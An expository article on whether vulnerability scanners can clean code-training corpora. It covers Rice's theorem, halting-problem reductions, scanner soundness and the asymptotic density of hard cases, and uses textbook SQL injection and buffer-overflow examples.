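# Rice's theorem, static analysis and the vulnerabilities left in filtered training code

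## What does it mean to filter a training corpus with a vulnerability scanner?

Language models that write code learn from very large collections of source code, most of it copied from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Some of that code has security flaws, which a model may learn. One remedy is to run a scanner over the collection before training and remove whatever it flags. A scanner, also called a static analyzer or SAST (static application security testing) tool, inspects code without running it and flags suspected vulnerabilities. Scanners make mistakes, and Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, seems to rule out one that never does. The questions are whether the code that remains after filtering still has exploitable flaws, how many, and whether a model trained on it reproduces them.

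A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can use to break a security requirement. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026), a survey of 246 scanners, lists the usual requirements as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system or its data. Many bugs threaten none of these and so are not vulnerabilities. The public CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has an entry for each publicly known vulnerability, and the public CWE list (Common Weakness Enumeration) categorizes the underlying mistakes.

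### How a corpus is built and filtered

None of the filtering steps listed for *The Stack v3*, the largest open code corpus, looks for vulnerabilities, and Hugging Face, the company that built it, names insecure code as a risk of models that generate code. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, started with a copy of 224 million GitHub repositories, crawled up to August 2025, that held more than 110 terabytes of code in 770 languages. It detected the language and license of each file and discarded files under restrictive licenses. It kept one file from each group of near-identical files and removed those that look like data or machine output, such as files with an average line longer than 100 characters. It also replaced the names, email addresses, passwords and keys it could find with placeholders, and grouped the remaining files by repository. That left 15.9 terabytes from 173 million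 repositories.

Some pipelines scan for malware, which is code written to do harm. Vulnerabilities are usually in code whose author meant no harm. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the antivirus program ClamAV on the previous version of the corpus and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. An antivirus program compares files with signatures of known malware, so it does not flag a carelessly written login page.

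A vulnerability filter adds one more pass. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They took about 24 million Python files from the first version of The Stack, extracted the functions, and kept those that came with a written description. After removing comments, tests and over-long functions, they had 4,413,130 functions for training. They scanned these with Semgrep, which compares code with a list of rules. They used 686 rules, 582 of them about security and the rest about matters such as correctness and maintainability. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions and found syntax errors in another 37,253. Dropping both groups left 4,156,154 functions, on which they trained a second copy of their model to compare with the one trained on the unfiltered set.

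In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) did the same on a smaller scale with Bandit, a free scanner for Python. They put each function in its own file, ran Bandit on it, and kept the function if Bandit reported nothing. This removed 6,965 of 113,811 functions, about 6%, where they had expected between 10% and 15%. They say that some of the discarded functions were probably safe, and that the dataset was too large to check by hand. The 6% is therefore the share of functions that Bandit flagged, and the share that are vulnerable could be lower or higher. The 5% that Semgrep flagged for Improta and colleagues is an even weaker measure of security, because it includes alarms about maintainability and style.

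Developers have reasons to filter training code for vulnerabilities. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) looked for known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2 without a scanner, by tracing each file through the version history of public projects and checking whether somebody had later fixed it. The cleaned and deduplicated corpus still held files vulnerable to 6,947 known CVEs. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, identifies the pretraining data as the root of insecure output and treats filtering as one countermeasure. A filter may also catch sabotage. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) uses Semgrep to look for examples that an attacker has planted in a training set. Sonar (2025), a scanner company, sells a service that finds and repairs flaws in code datasets, whereas the academic filters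 only delete flawed examples.

Deleting every function that the scanner flags also removes safe functions flagged by mistake. If those safe functions resemble one another, the model may be trained on too little of some legitimate kind of code.

### One database query, written in one file and in two

A short example shows what a scanner has to work with. This Python function looks up a user in a database:

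```python
def find_user(request, db):
    name = request.args["name"]
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The function takes a name from a web request and inserts it into the text of a SQL database query. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name makes the query's condition true for every row, so the database returns the whole table. This vulnerability is called SQL injection (CWE-89). The fix is to put a placeholder in the query and pass the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of the command.

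Now split the same code across two files:

```python
# web.py
def handle(request, db):
    return find_user(db, request.args["name"])

# users.py
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The program behaves as before, but nothing in `users.py` shows where `name` comes from. A scanner given only that file can flag every query made by joining strings, which catches this one but also flags harmless queries whose parts are all fixed. Or it can flag only queries that outside input visibly reaches, in which case it misses this one.

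Semgrep, the company behind the scanner, documents nearly the same pair of cases. With a rule that tracks user input, the free edition flags a call that joins "Select * from" to input fetched in the same function, but not when the input comes from another function. The paid edition flags both and can follow the input through several files. Semgrep warns on its download page that the free edition "will miss many true positives" in security work, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells the paid edition.

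A false negative is a vulnerable item that the scanner misses, and a false positive is a safe item that it flags. Recall is the share of vulnerable items that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 functions, 50 of which are vulnerable. If a scanner flags 20 of the 50 vulnerable functions and 19 of the 950 safe ones, its recall is 40% and its false-positive rate is 2%. The filter deletes the 39 flagged functions and keeps 961, 30 of which are vulnerable.

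These definitions leave open what an item is and what counts as flagging it, and researchers define both differently. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested scanners on 20,000 C and C++ cases, half vulnerable and half repaired. They counted a vulnerable case as caught if the scanner raised any qualifying alarm in the files that the repair touched, even an alarm about something else. This rule can overstate how well a scanner finds bugs, but it suits a filter rather well, because an alarm raised for the wrong reason still removes the file.

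The two-file example raises a harder problem, which is how to count vulnerabilities. Without its callers, `find_user` is neither clearly vulnerable nor clearly safe, because no attacker can reach the query if every caller passes a fixed string. Either way, a model trained on it could pick up the habit of joining strings, which is a reason to delete it. But anyone counting the vulnerabilities in a corpus of loose functions has to decide how to treat such cases.

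### Three families of scanner

Pattern-based scanners match code against a list of known dangerous forms. Most do more than search for words. Bandit, as Xia and Alalfi describe it, parses each file into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the statements and expressions nest, and runs a set of checks as it walks the tree. It needs only source text and can scan a single file on its own. Such tools do well when the dangerous code is present in the text, like a query built from strings. According to *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on insecure generated code, they do worse when the flaw is missing code, such as an omitted permission check, because there is often nothing for a rule to match.

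Data-flow scanners trace how values move through a program. The type most used for security is taint tracking, which *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) explains with three terms. A source is where untrusted data enters, a sink is an operation that such data could subvert, and a sanitizer is a step that makes the data safe. The scanner reports any path from source to sink that has no sanitizer on it. In the example, the web request is the source and `db.execute` is the sink. To connect them across two files, the scanner needs both files and a way to work out which functions call which. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, does this by turning the whole program into a database and querying it. For compiled languages, it traditionally monitored the project's build to determine how the parts of the program connect.

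Abstract interpretation computes a simplified description that covers every possible run of a program, such as the range of values each variable could take. If the description shows that an index always stays within its array, no run can use it to read past the end. NIST, the US standards institute, has examined two tools of this kind, Astrée and Frama-C with its Eva plug-in. To account for every run, the analysis needs the complete program, or a stand-in for each missing part, and facts about the machine and compiler.

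A single product can combine techniques from more than one family. The free edition of Semgrep, for example, mainly matches patterns but also tracks taint within a single function.

### Why loose files favour tools that need no build

Building a program means compiling it together with the libraries it uses, which is hard to do with code in a training corpus. Improta and colleagues chose Semgrep partly because it works without compilation, which suits code from thousands of projects. Xia and Alalfi put each function alone in a temporary file, where it could not have formed a working program. Even intact projects stop compiling as their tools and libraries change. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which only 38% of the change history of 100 Java projects still compiled.

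Newer corpora keep each repository's files together, which should make it easier to scan whole projects, but deduplication can remove files the scan needs. The training version of The Stack v3 keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates across all of GitHub, so a project can lack a file its build requires because the copy that was kept belongs to another project. A developer who wants to scan whole projects would do better to start from the full corpus, which retains the duplicates, and remove them after filtering.

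According to GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning for compiled languages*, CodeQL can now analyze C, C++, C#, Java and Rust without a build. Results may be less accurate if CodeQL infers the project's dependencies incorrectly or if the build would have generated some of the code. This mode helps when a repository's build is broken, but it helps much less with a single function whose callers and libraries are missing. Deep analysis also takes time and memory. By default, Semgrep's paid edition falls back to analyzing one file at a time when a cross-file scan uses more than 5 gigabytes of memory during preparation or runs longer than three hours.

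Scanners that don't need to build the code can report success even when their analysis is incomplete. In tests by Tang and colleagues, every Semgrep run reported success, but 79% of the cases produced messages about code the tool could not parse or rules that timed out. A filter that keeps every file without an alert will also keep files the scanner could not fully analyze, unless its developer reads the messages. Improta and colleagues avoided part of the problem by deleting functions with syntax errors.

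### Two meanings of "sound"

A scanner is sound if it has no false negatives for a stated property under stated assumptions. A scanner may be sound for reads past the end of an array but not detect SQL injection at all. Its guarantee also no longer holds if the assumptions are broken, for example if the program runs on a machine with different number sizes from those assumed.

Some authors use "sound" for the opposite guarantee, that a tool raises no false alarms. NIST's *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, the rules for a 2017–2020 evaluation of scanners, says "Sound means every finding is correct" and uses "completeness" to mean producing a finding for every site. By this definition, a tool that only reports bugs is sound if it raises no false alarms, however many vulnerabilities it misses. NIST also accepts findings of the form "this site is not buggy", and for a tool that issues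 those, a missed bug is an incorrect finding. In its announcement on PresseBox, the maker of Astrée counts passing a location without an alarm as a finding, and concludes that a tool must find all defects to qualify. A vendor who calls a scanner sound could therefore mean that it raises no false alarms or that it misses no bugs.

### The argument under test

The argument against relying on a filter has four steps, which concern, in order, mathematics, tools, a particular body of code and a model's behaviour. Because each step is about a different subject, each needs its own support.

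1. **Vulnerability is undecidable.** A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input in finite time. The support here is Rice's theorem, which concerns semantic properties: properties of what a program does when run, as opposed to how its text looks. The step needs a definition of vulnerability to which the theorem applies.
2. **So every scanner misses some vulnerable programs.** False alarms are errors too, so this step needs a reason why a scanner's errors must include misses. Tests can show that particular scanners miss vulnerabilities, which is a narrower claim than one about every scanner.
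3. **So the filtered corpus contains some of them.** A theorem about all possible programs has to connect with one finite collection that people happened to write. The relevant facts are how common vulnerabilities are in that collection and what share of them the scanner catches.
4. **So a model trained on the corpus learns to write them.** This is a claim about learning, and testing it means training models on filtered code and inspecting what they produce.

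## What does Rice's theorem prove about scanners, and what does it leave open?

By Rice's theorem, if a question concerns only what a program computes, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states the main result as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". Applying the theorem to scanners takes some care, because whether code is vulnerable is not quite a question about what the code computes.

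### The theorem

If we number all the programs in some language 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can write φₑ for the function that program e computes. This function has no value for any input on which the program runs forever. For any set S of these functions, such as those that return 0 for every input, the index set {e : φₑ ∈ S} is the set of all programs that compute a function in S. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives Rice's theorem in this form: the index set is undecidable whenever S is non-trivial, meaning that S includes at least one computable function and leaves out at least one.

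Index sets are extensional, meaning that if two programs compute the same function, either both are in the set or neither is. The property "returns 0 for every input" is extensional, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because adding blank lines can take a program past the limit without changing what it computes. An algorithm can decide the second property by counting lines.

To prove the theorem, suppose an algorithm could decide the index set. Let i be a program in the set and j a program outside it. A standard result called the recursion theorem lets us write a program e that runs the algorithm on e's own text. If the algorithm decides that e is in the set, e then behaves exactly like j. Otherwise, e behaves like i. The algorithm is wrong about e either way, so no such algorithm exists.

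### A proof for out-of-bounds writes

A more direct proof is useful for security. It starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves it for every program. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

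Take any program M, with its input fixed, and wrap it in a small C function:

```c
void serve(int index, int value) {
    int table[10];
    simulate_M();            /* runs M, using only its own memory */
    table[index] = value;    /* nothing checks that index is 0 to 9 */
}
```

The numbers `index` and `value` come from a request that an attacker can send. The table has ten slots, so an attacker who sends 5000 as the index overwrites memory outside the table.

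1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. It finishes on every program and flags exactly those in which an attacker can cause a write outside an array.
2. `simulate_M` runs M in an interpreter that checks every memory access, so the simulation never writes outside an array, whatever M does.
3. If M halts, the program reaches its last line and the attacker's write goes through. The program is vulnerable.
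4. If M never halts, the program never reaches its last line, and no unsafe write can happen.
5. The detector therefore flags the program exactly when M halts. Building the wrapper only takes pasting M into a template, so the detector would solve the halting problem for every M. Turing's result rules that out.

Even if programmers dismiss servers that hang as faulty anyway, a detector that only has to be right about programs that always finish is still impossible, as Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) prove in their textbook *Static Program Analysis*. A set of lecture notes with the same title, based on notes by Tom Reps, illustrates why with a program that runs M for a random number of steps and then stops. In the example above, the attacker's request could supply that number, and the program could make the write only if M has halted by then. This program finishes on every request, but some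 request triggers the write if and only if M halts.

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not cover out-of-bounds writes. Two programs can return the same output for every input even if one of them writes past the end of an array, into memory that nothing reads afterwards. Whether a program can write outside an array is therefore not a property of the function it computes. The proof above still works because it relies on the halting problem, not on Rice's theorem. Møller and Schwartzbach avoid this problem by treating failure as a possible outcome of a run, alongside accepting and rejecting the input.

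If the last line of the wrapper instead inserted text from the request into a database query, the same proof would show that SQL injection is undecidable. The first step of the argument against filtering, that vulnerability is undecidable, therefore holds for any flaw that can be put in that line.

### Misses or false alarms

The second step, that every scanner misses some vulnerable programs, does not follow. *Static Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, lists three requirements for a perfect analyzer: it misses no errors, raises no false alarms and always terminates. The halting proof shows that no scanner meets all three, but a scanner can easily meet two. For example, a scanner that flags every program always terminates and misses no errors, while one that flags no program always terminates and raises no false alarms.

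So a scanner that always finishes must miss some vulnerable programs or flag some safe ones, and its designer can choose to make only the second kind of error. For example, a filter that deletes the whole corpus misses no vulnerable programs, but it leaves nothing to train on. The theorem does not settle whether a scanner can miss no vulnerable programs and still keep most of the safe code, which is an engineering question.

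Programmers already use tools that err on the side of rejection. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that the type checker of a language like Java may reject programs that could never hit a type error when run. The programmer then rewrites the code until it passes. No programmer rewrites the code that a corpus filter rejects, so each false alarm removes a piece of training code.

Many scanners for real languages also miss vulnerabilities. Møller and Schwartzbach say that modern analyzers often "cut corners", giving up the guarantee of missing nothing in return for fewer false alarms and more speed. Their example is reflection in Java, a feature that lets a program choose at run time which code to call. A scanner that assumed such a call could reach any code would miss nothing there but would raise a great many alarms. These misses come from a design decision, and a different design could avoid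 them by accepting more false alarms or slower analysis.

A scanner can also leave a file undecided. The notes based on Reps's describe analyzers that return true, false or unknown, and are always right when they return true or false. This does not help a filter much, because the developer still has to keep or delete each file. Keeping the unknown files lets through any vulnerable ones among them, and deleting them also removes the safe ones.

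### Searching for a flaw and proving there is none

The third way to meet two of the requirements is to give up on always finishing. One finite run is enough to prove that a program can write outside an array, and a systematic search will find such a run if there is one. The search runs the program for one step on the first possible input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on, so every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) call this procedure dovetailing in *Elusive but Coverable*, and Rice used the same idea to list programs that produce some given output.

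If the program is safe, the search runs forever, and no one watching can tell whether to keep waiting. No other procedure can confirm every safe program. If one existed, a developer could run it alongside the search, and one of the two would always finish. Together they would form the perfect detector that Rice's theorem rules out. Rice proved a case of this asymmetry: an algorithm can list all the programs that produce some output, but none can list all those that produce no output. Developers can still prove that particular programs are safe, but no single method of proof works for every safe program.

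Fuzzing is a practical technique similar to this search, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) imagines a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, and says it is unclear what to conclude about the vulnerabilities that remain.

The search works only for flaws that show up in a finite run. Suppose an attacker can send a request that makes a server loop forever. However long a tester watches, the server might be about to reply, so running the program can't, in general, prove that the flaw is there.

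### Analyzers, verifiers and the lack of a best tool

Most real tools return less than a full verdict, such as a range of possible values for a variable. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) proves a version of Rice's theorem for such tools. It starts with a domain, which is a collection of assertions about programs, such as "any output is between 1 and 5". An analyzer takes a program and returns one assertion from the domain. A verifier takes a program and an assertion and returns either "true" or "don't know". Both must always finish.

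An analyzer is sound if the assertion it returns always holds for the program. A sound analyzer is also precise if no stronger assertion in the domain would hold. A verifier is sound if it returns "true" only for assertions that hold, and a sound verifier is also precise if it returns "true" for all of them. If the assertion is "this program never writes outside an array", a sound verifier never clears a program that can make such a write, but an imprecise one raises false alarms by failing to clear some safe programs.

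Soundness is easy to achieve without precision. An analyzer can always return an assertion that is true of every program, and a verifier can always return "don't know". Cousot and colleagues prove that, for domains whose assertions depend only on a program's inputs and outputs, a sound analyzer is precise only if every assertion in the domain is true of all programs or of none. The same holds for sound verifiers under two mild conditions. The verifier must be able to confirm at least one assertion about each program, and when it confirms an assertion, it must also confirm every weaker one.

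Therefore, no nontrivial domain of this kind has a best analyzer. Suppose a sound analyzer returns a needlessly weak assertion about some program Q. A developer can add a line that checks whether the input matches the text of Q and, if so, returns a stronger correct assertion. The new analyzer is still sound, and it is more precise on Q. Møller and Schwartzbach mention that this permanent room for improvement is jokingly called the "full employment theorem" for designers of static analyses.

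Any scanner that always finishes must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, say 1,000, adding the right answer for each would make it perfect, and the halting proof rules that out. However, the programs it gets wrong could all be ones that nobody would ever write.

Carpenter and Giacobazzi study whether a developer can learn in advance which programs a sound tool based on abstract interpretation will handle without false alarms. They fix a condition on the input and ask for which programs the simplified description loses no precision. They prove that when an abstraction discards some but not all information, no algorithm can list exactly those programs. Under mild assumptions, no algorithm can list the remaining programs either.

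Cousot and colleagues also ask whether finding a true assertion is harder than checking one. Any analyzer can serve as a verifier by testing whether the assertion it returns implies the one in question. If the domain is finite, a verifier can also serve as an analyzer by checking every assertion and keeping the strongest one it confirms. The verifier must meet the two conditions above and, when it confirms two assertions, must also confirm their combination if the domain has one.

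For infinite domains the conversion fails in general, and in that sense analysis is strictly harder than verification. The proof uses the assertions "halts on input 0 within n steps", one for each number n, plus one assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of these by running the program for n steps. An equivalent analyzer would solve the halting problem, because it would have to return the exact number of steps for a program that halts and the always-true assertion for one that does not. The theorem is worded as if it applied to every infinite domain, but the proof covers only this one, and for some others the conversion is easy. If the assertions are "the program text is at most n characters long", an analyzer can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the verifier confirms one.

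The distinction makes no difference to a filter that only sorts code into a fixed list of CWE categories, because its domain is finite. It matters for tools that work out ranges of values, because there are infinitely many possible ranges and code scraped from GitHub seldom includes assertions for a verifier to check.

### A finite corpus has a correct table of answers

The third step of the argument against filtering moves from all possible programs to one corpus, and Rice's theorem does not support that move. Undecidability rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, but a detector for one corpus only has to be right about the functions in it. Improta and colleagues' filter, for example, passed 4,156,154 functions. If a definition makes each of them either vulnerable or not, then a table of correct answers exists, and a program that looks up its answers there is a perfect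 detector for that corpus.

Rice made the same reservation in 1953: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The patch that improves an analyzer on one program Q is such a method, a lookup table whose only entry is the answer for Q. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also warns against reading the theorem as a claim about individual cases.

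A table can exist without anyone knowing how to fill it in, and even a few lines of code can be extremely hard to analyze. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a loop that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. In 1937 Lothar Collatz conjectured that the loop always stops. By 2020 people had checked every starting number up to 2⁶⁸, but nobody had proved the conjecture for all numbers. If a server ran this loop on a number of any size from a request, an attacker could hang the server if and only if the conjecture is false.

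Their other example tests whether the cubes of three whole numbers add up to 42. Whether any three numbers pass was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when researchers found a solution after more than a million hours of computing. An unsafe write placed behind that test would have been a real vulnerability even before anyone knew the test could pass. Questions about single programs can sometimes be settled, as this one was. The example doesn't show how often code in a real corpus is anything like this hard to analyze.

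Spring applies the theorem to real software and concludes that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. The argument uses a function that labels each state of any machine, on any input, as secure or insecure. Computing this function would require knowing how many states the machine goes through, and therefore whether it halts, so no algorithm can compute it.

This establishes that no general method can find all vulnerabilities, but not that any particular program has one. For example, a program that prints one fixed line and stops contains no out-of-bounds write. Spring also wrongly treats "undecidable" as a synonym for "uncountable". The set of programs that can write outside an array is undecidable but countable, since dovetailing can list them all. The conclusion may well be true of large systems, but it needs evidence about those systems.

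### Flaws that are visible in the text

Rice's theorem does not cover syntactic properties, which depend on how the code is written. An algorithm can decide whether a file contains a call to a certain function, or whether it builds a database query by joining strings. A filter could therefore delete every function that builds a query this way, but it would be an imperfect detector of SQL injection, because it would also delete harmless queries and miss injections written in other ways.

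*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), a reply to Spring, relies on this distinction. It describes a program that keeps generating modules, each with the same five vulnerabilities, so the total eventually passes any limit. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from counting them, because the flaws are written into the modules' template, which anyone can check. The construction proves that a single program can have an unlimited number of vulnerabilities. However, the program was designed for this proof, so it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities ordinary code has.

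### Computers with finite memory

The halting proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A machine with finitely many states and no outside input must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. In principle, then, an algorithm can decide whether the machine halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state.

Checking every possible state of a program is impossible in practice. Spring calculates that a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states, and cryptographers consider a search through about 10^77 possibilities infeasible. Spring adds that a program connected to a network can keep reading and writing data indefinitely, so a machine with unlimited memory is the better model for it.

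Analyzers don't check states one at a time, which these numbers would make impossible. In Spring's own example, a loop over a one-kilobyte array can put that memory into 2^8192 different states, but a single statement about the loop can cover all of them. Spring replies that summarizing each kilobyte of the 3.5 gigabytes in this way would still leave 10^1,028,912 combinations of statements. That count, too, would be an obstacle only if a tool had to go through the combinations one by one. The length of a safety proof depends on how the program is built and has little to do with the size of its memory.

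### Flaws that depend on a specification

Some questions about vulnerability can't be answered from the code alone. Spring gives the example of a DNS server, which looks up the internet addresses that belong to domain names. Its owner may run it as a public service that anyone on the internet can query. If the same software is meant for one organization's network, answering queries from outside that network violates the security policy.

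Møller and Schwartzbach similarly distinguish generic errors, such as reading outside an array, from properties that a programmer has to specify for each program. Scanners do best with generic errors because detecting them doesn't require a description of what the program is for. Design flaws are even harder to find. Spring notes that a design can be insecure even when a tool verifies that the program follows it exactly.

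The obstacle in these cases is missing information, which even a perfect detector for out-of-bounds writes would not supply. Likewise, if a training file contains `find_user` but not its callers, no analysis of that file can determine whether an attacker can exploit the function.

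## Does undecidability say how many vulnerable programs get through?

Undecidability does not determine how many vulnerable programs get through. If a question is undecidable, every algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be extremely rare or very common. For the halting problem, mathematicians have found that how common they are depends on the programming language and on how one counts programs.

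### An undecidable problem that is almost always easy

In the Post correspondence problem, the input is a list of pairs of words, such as (a, ab) and (bc, c). The question is whether some sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same text when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined. Here the answer is yes, because a + bc and ab + c both spell abc. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can answer this for every list.

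Even so, *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (Jockusch and Schupp, 2016) explains that a quick check settles almost every list. In any solution, both words of the first pair begin the same text, so one of them must be the beginning of the other. If the list has no such pair, it has no solution. Otherwise the check leaves the question open. The check is never wrong, and for lists of up to 20 pairs with words of up to 20 letters, it leaves less than 0.1% of lists open. That share shrinks towards zero as the limit on pairs and letters rises.

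"Almost every" has an exact meaning here. For a set S of inputs, take the share of all inputs up to size n that belong to S, and let n grow:

density(S) = lim (n → ∞) of [inputs in S of size at most n] / [all inputs of size at most n]

If this limit exists, it is the asymptotic density of S. (Some authors count only inputs of size exactly n.) A set of density one can still leave out infinitely many inputs. For example, the positive whole numbers that are not powers of 2 have density one, even though there are infinitely many powers of 2. Only 20 of the first million positive whole numbers are powers of 2.

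Jockusch and Schupp turn any undecidable yes-or-no question about numbers into an equally undecidable one that is easy for nearly all numbers. The new question has the same answer for 2ⁿ as the old one has for n, and the answer is "no" for every number that isn't a power of 2. An algorithm that returns "no" for every number except powers of 2 is therefore right on a set of density one.

### Random Turing machines fall off the tape

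Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One*, proved that the halting problem itself can be easy in this sense. They used a common kind of Turing machine, a simplified computer whose head moves along a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The tape has a left end but no right end. The machine has n states plus a halt state, and for each combination of state and symbol, a rule gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. If the head moves off the left end, the computation stops but does not count as halting.

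There are (4(n+1))²ⁿ programs with n states. The theorem is that some set B of programs has these properties:

- The share of n-state programs that are in B approaches 100% as n grows.
- An algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a program is in B.
- An algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a program in B halts when it starts on a tape of 0s.

The proof takes B to be the programs that either halt or fall off the tape before they repeat a state. Running a program for n steps is enough to find out whether it is in B and, if so, whether it halts. The rest of the proof shows that almost every program is in B:

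1. In a random program with very many states, each rule leads to a random state. For any fixed number of steps k, the machine will therefore almost certainly not return to a state it has already used.
2. The rule for an unused state is random too, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. It wanders at random.
3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a head wandering like this eventually falls off the left end with probability one. We can therefore choose k so that it almost certainly falls off within k steps, and then choose n large enough that repeated states are rare in those steps.

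Half of all programs crash on the first step by running off the end of the tape. Programs that halt before repeating a state have density zero, so the algorithm succeeds almost entirely by recognizing programs that crash. The same method answers other undecidable questions for almost every program, such as whether it halts on only finitely many inputs.

If the tape has no left end, the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov could then settle only about 13.5% of programs, those with no rule that leads to the halt state, and they left open whether a better algorithm exists. *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines* (Rybalov, 2017) shows that the original result can fail even on a one-ended tape. Rybalov considered only programs that do not mention high-numbered states near the beginning. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this form, but no algorithm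 that is never wrong can decide halting on a density-one set of these programs.

Even on the original machines, the hard cases cannot become rare too quickly. In *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) proved that the halting problem stays undecidable on every "strongly generic" set, one whose exceptions become rare exponentially fast. They also proved a version of Rice's theorem for such sets.

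Random programs in other languages vary just as much. David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009), in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*, found that almost every random program in the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions, is certain to stop. In combinatory logic, an equally powerful language without variables, almost no random program is certain to stop, because any given piece of code, including one that runs forever, turns up in almost every large random program. *Combinatorics of λ-terms* (Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues, 2016) measures the size of lambda-calculus programs differently and includes programs with undefined variables. By that count, almost no lambda-calculus program is certain to stop.

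### Languages in which the errors do not vanish

*Universality and Almost Decidability* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) shows how to build languages of both kinds. It starts with any language that can express every computation and numbers its programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one new language, program number y² does what program y did in the original, and every program whose number is not a square returns 0 and stops. Halting is then easy to decide for the programs with non-square numbers, which form a set of density one.

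In another new language, every odd number is a copy of old program 1, every number divisible by 2 but not by 4 is a copy of program 2, and so on. Copies of program m make up a share of 1/2ᵐ of all programs. An algorithm that is never wrong and answers on a set of density one must answer for at least one copy of each program, because skipping every copy of program m would leave a share of at least 1/2ᵐ unanswered. It would then solve the halting problem for the old language, which is impossible. *Generically undecidable and hard problems* (2024) describes this use of many equivalent inputs, called cloning, as the main ingredient of a general method for constructing problems that stay undecidable on almost all inputs.

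*Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) excludes contrived languages by requiring the language to be optimal. Programs are strings of bits that take no input. A language is optimal if, for any other language V, there is a constant c such that its shortest program for any output V can produce is at most c bits longer than V's shortest. The language of squares is not optimal because squaring a program's number roughly doubles its length.

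For an algorithm A, let εₙ(A) be the share of programs of at most n bits for which A gives a wrong answer, or none, about halting. For every optimal language, Bienvenu and colleagues prove the following:

- For each algorithm A, there is a positive number that εₙ(A) stays above once n is large enough.
- There is also a single positive number, the same for all algorithms, that every algorithm's error share exceeds at infinitely many lengths n.
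- For any positive target, however small, some algorithm gets its error share below the target at infinitely many lengths.
- If the algorithm may stay silent but must never be wrong, whether it can still meet every such target depends on which optimal language it is for.

The first two results also hold for algorithms that make random choices. The proof of the first starts from the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knew this number could run every program of at most n bits until that many had halted, and would then know that the rest run forever. They could then find a string that none of the programs outputs, so the number must take about n bits to describe. An algorithm that was wrong on a very small share of programs would give a close estimate of the number, and correcting the estimate would take too few bits.

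*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2014) studies the language closest to one that people use, which is C++ on Linux with unlimited memory and no comments in the code. A tester takes a program and its input file, with a combined size of n bytes, and answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the program halts on that input. Its "yes" and "no" answers are always right. Valmari proves that for each such tester there is a positive number c such that, for every large enough n, at least a share c of all cases halt but get "I don't know", and at least a share c run forever and get the same answer.

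Valmari also adapts a result by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler to show that one positive lower bound holds for all testers, though only at infinitely many sizes. For testers that always answer but may be wrong, the same holds for the share of wrong answers.

The guaranteed share, c, is positive but can be extremely small. For a single tester, the proof gives c = 256^−(p+1), where p is the size in bytes of a program that contains the tester. If p is 1,000, c is less than one in 10²⁴¹⁰, and real scanners are much larger than 1,000 bytes. The actual share could be far higher, but the theorem gives no way to find it.

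Valmari excludes comments because most long C++ programs are shorter programs padded with comments, and these would dominate any count. Valmari calls such side effects of counting "an anomaly stealing the result". Failure to compile causes another, because random text is almost never valid C++. If a program that does not compile counts as one that never halts, a compiler alone can decide whether the program halts in nearly every case.

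Ignored text can also change the result. Suppose a language ignores any text after the end of a program, so most long programs are short ones followed by junk. If the question is whether a program halts on an empty input, a tester with a table of answers for the short programs can keep the share it fails on below any chosen target at every size. But if each program is given its own full text as input, the junk is part of the input, and every tester fails on at least some fixed positive share of programs at infinitely many sizes.

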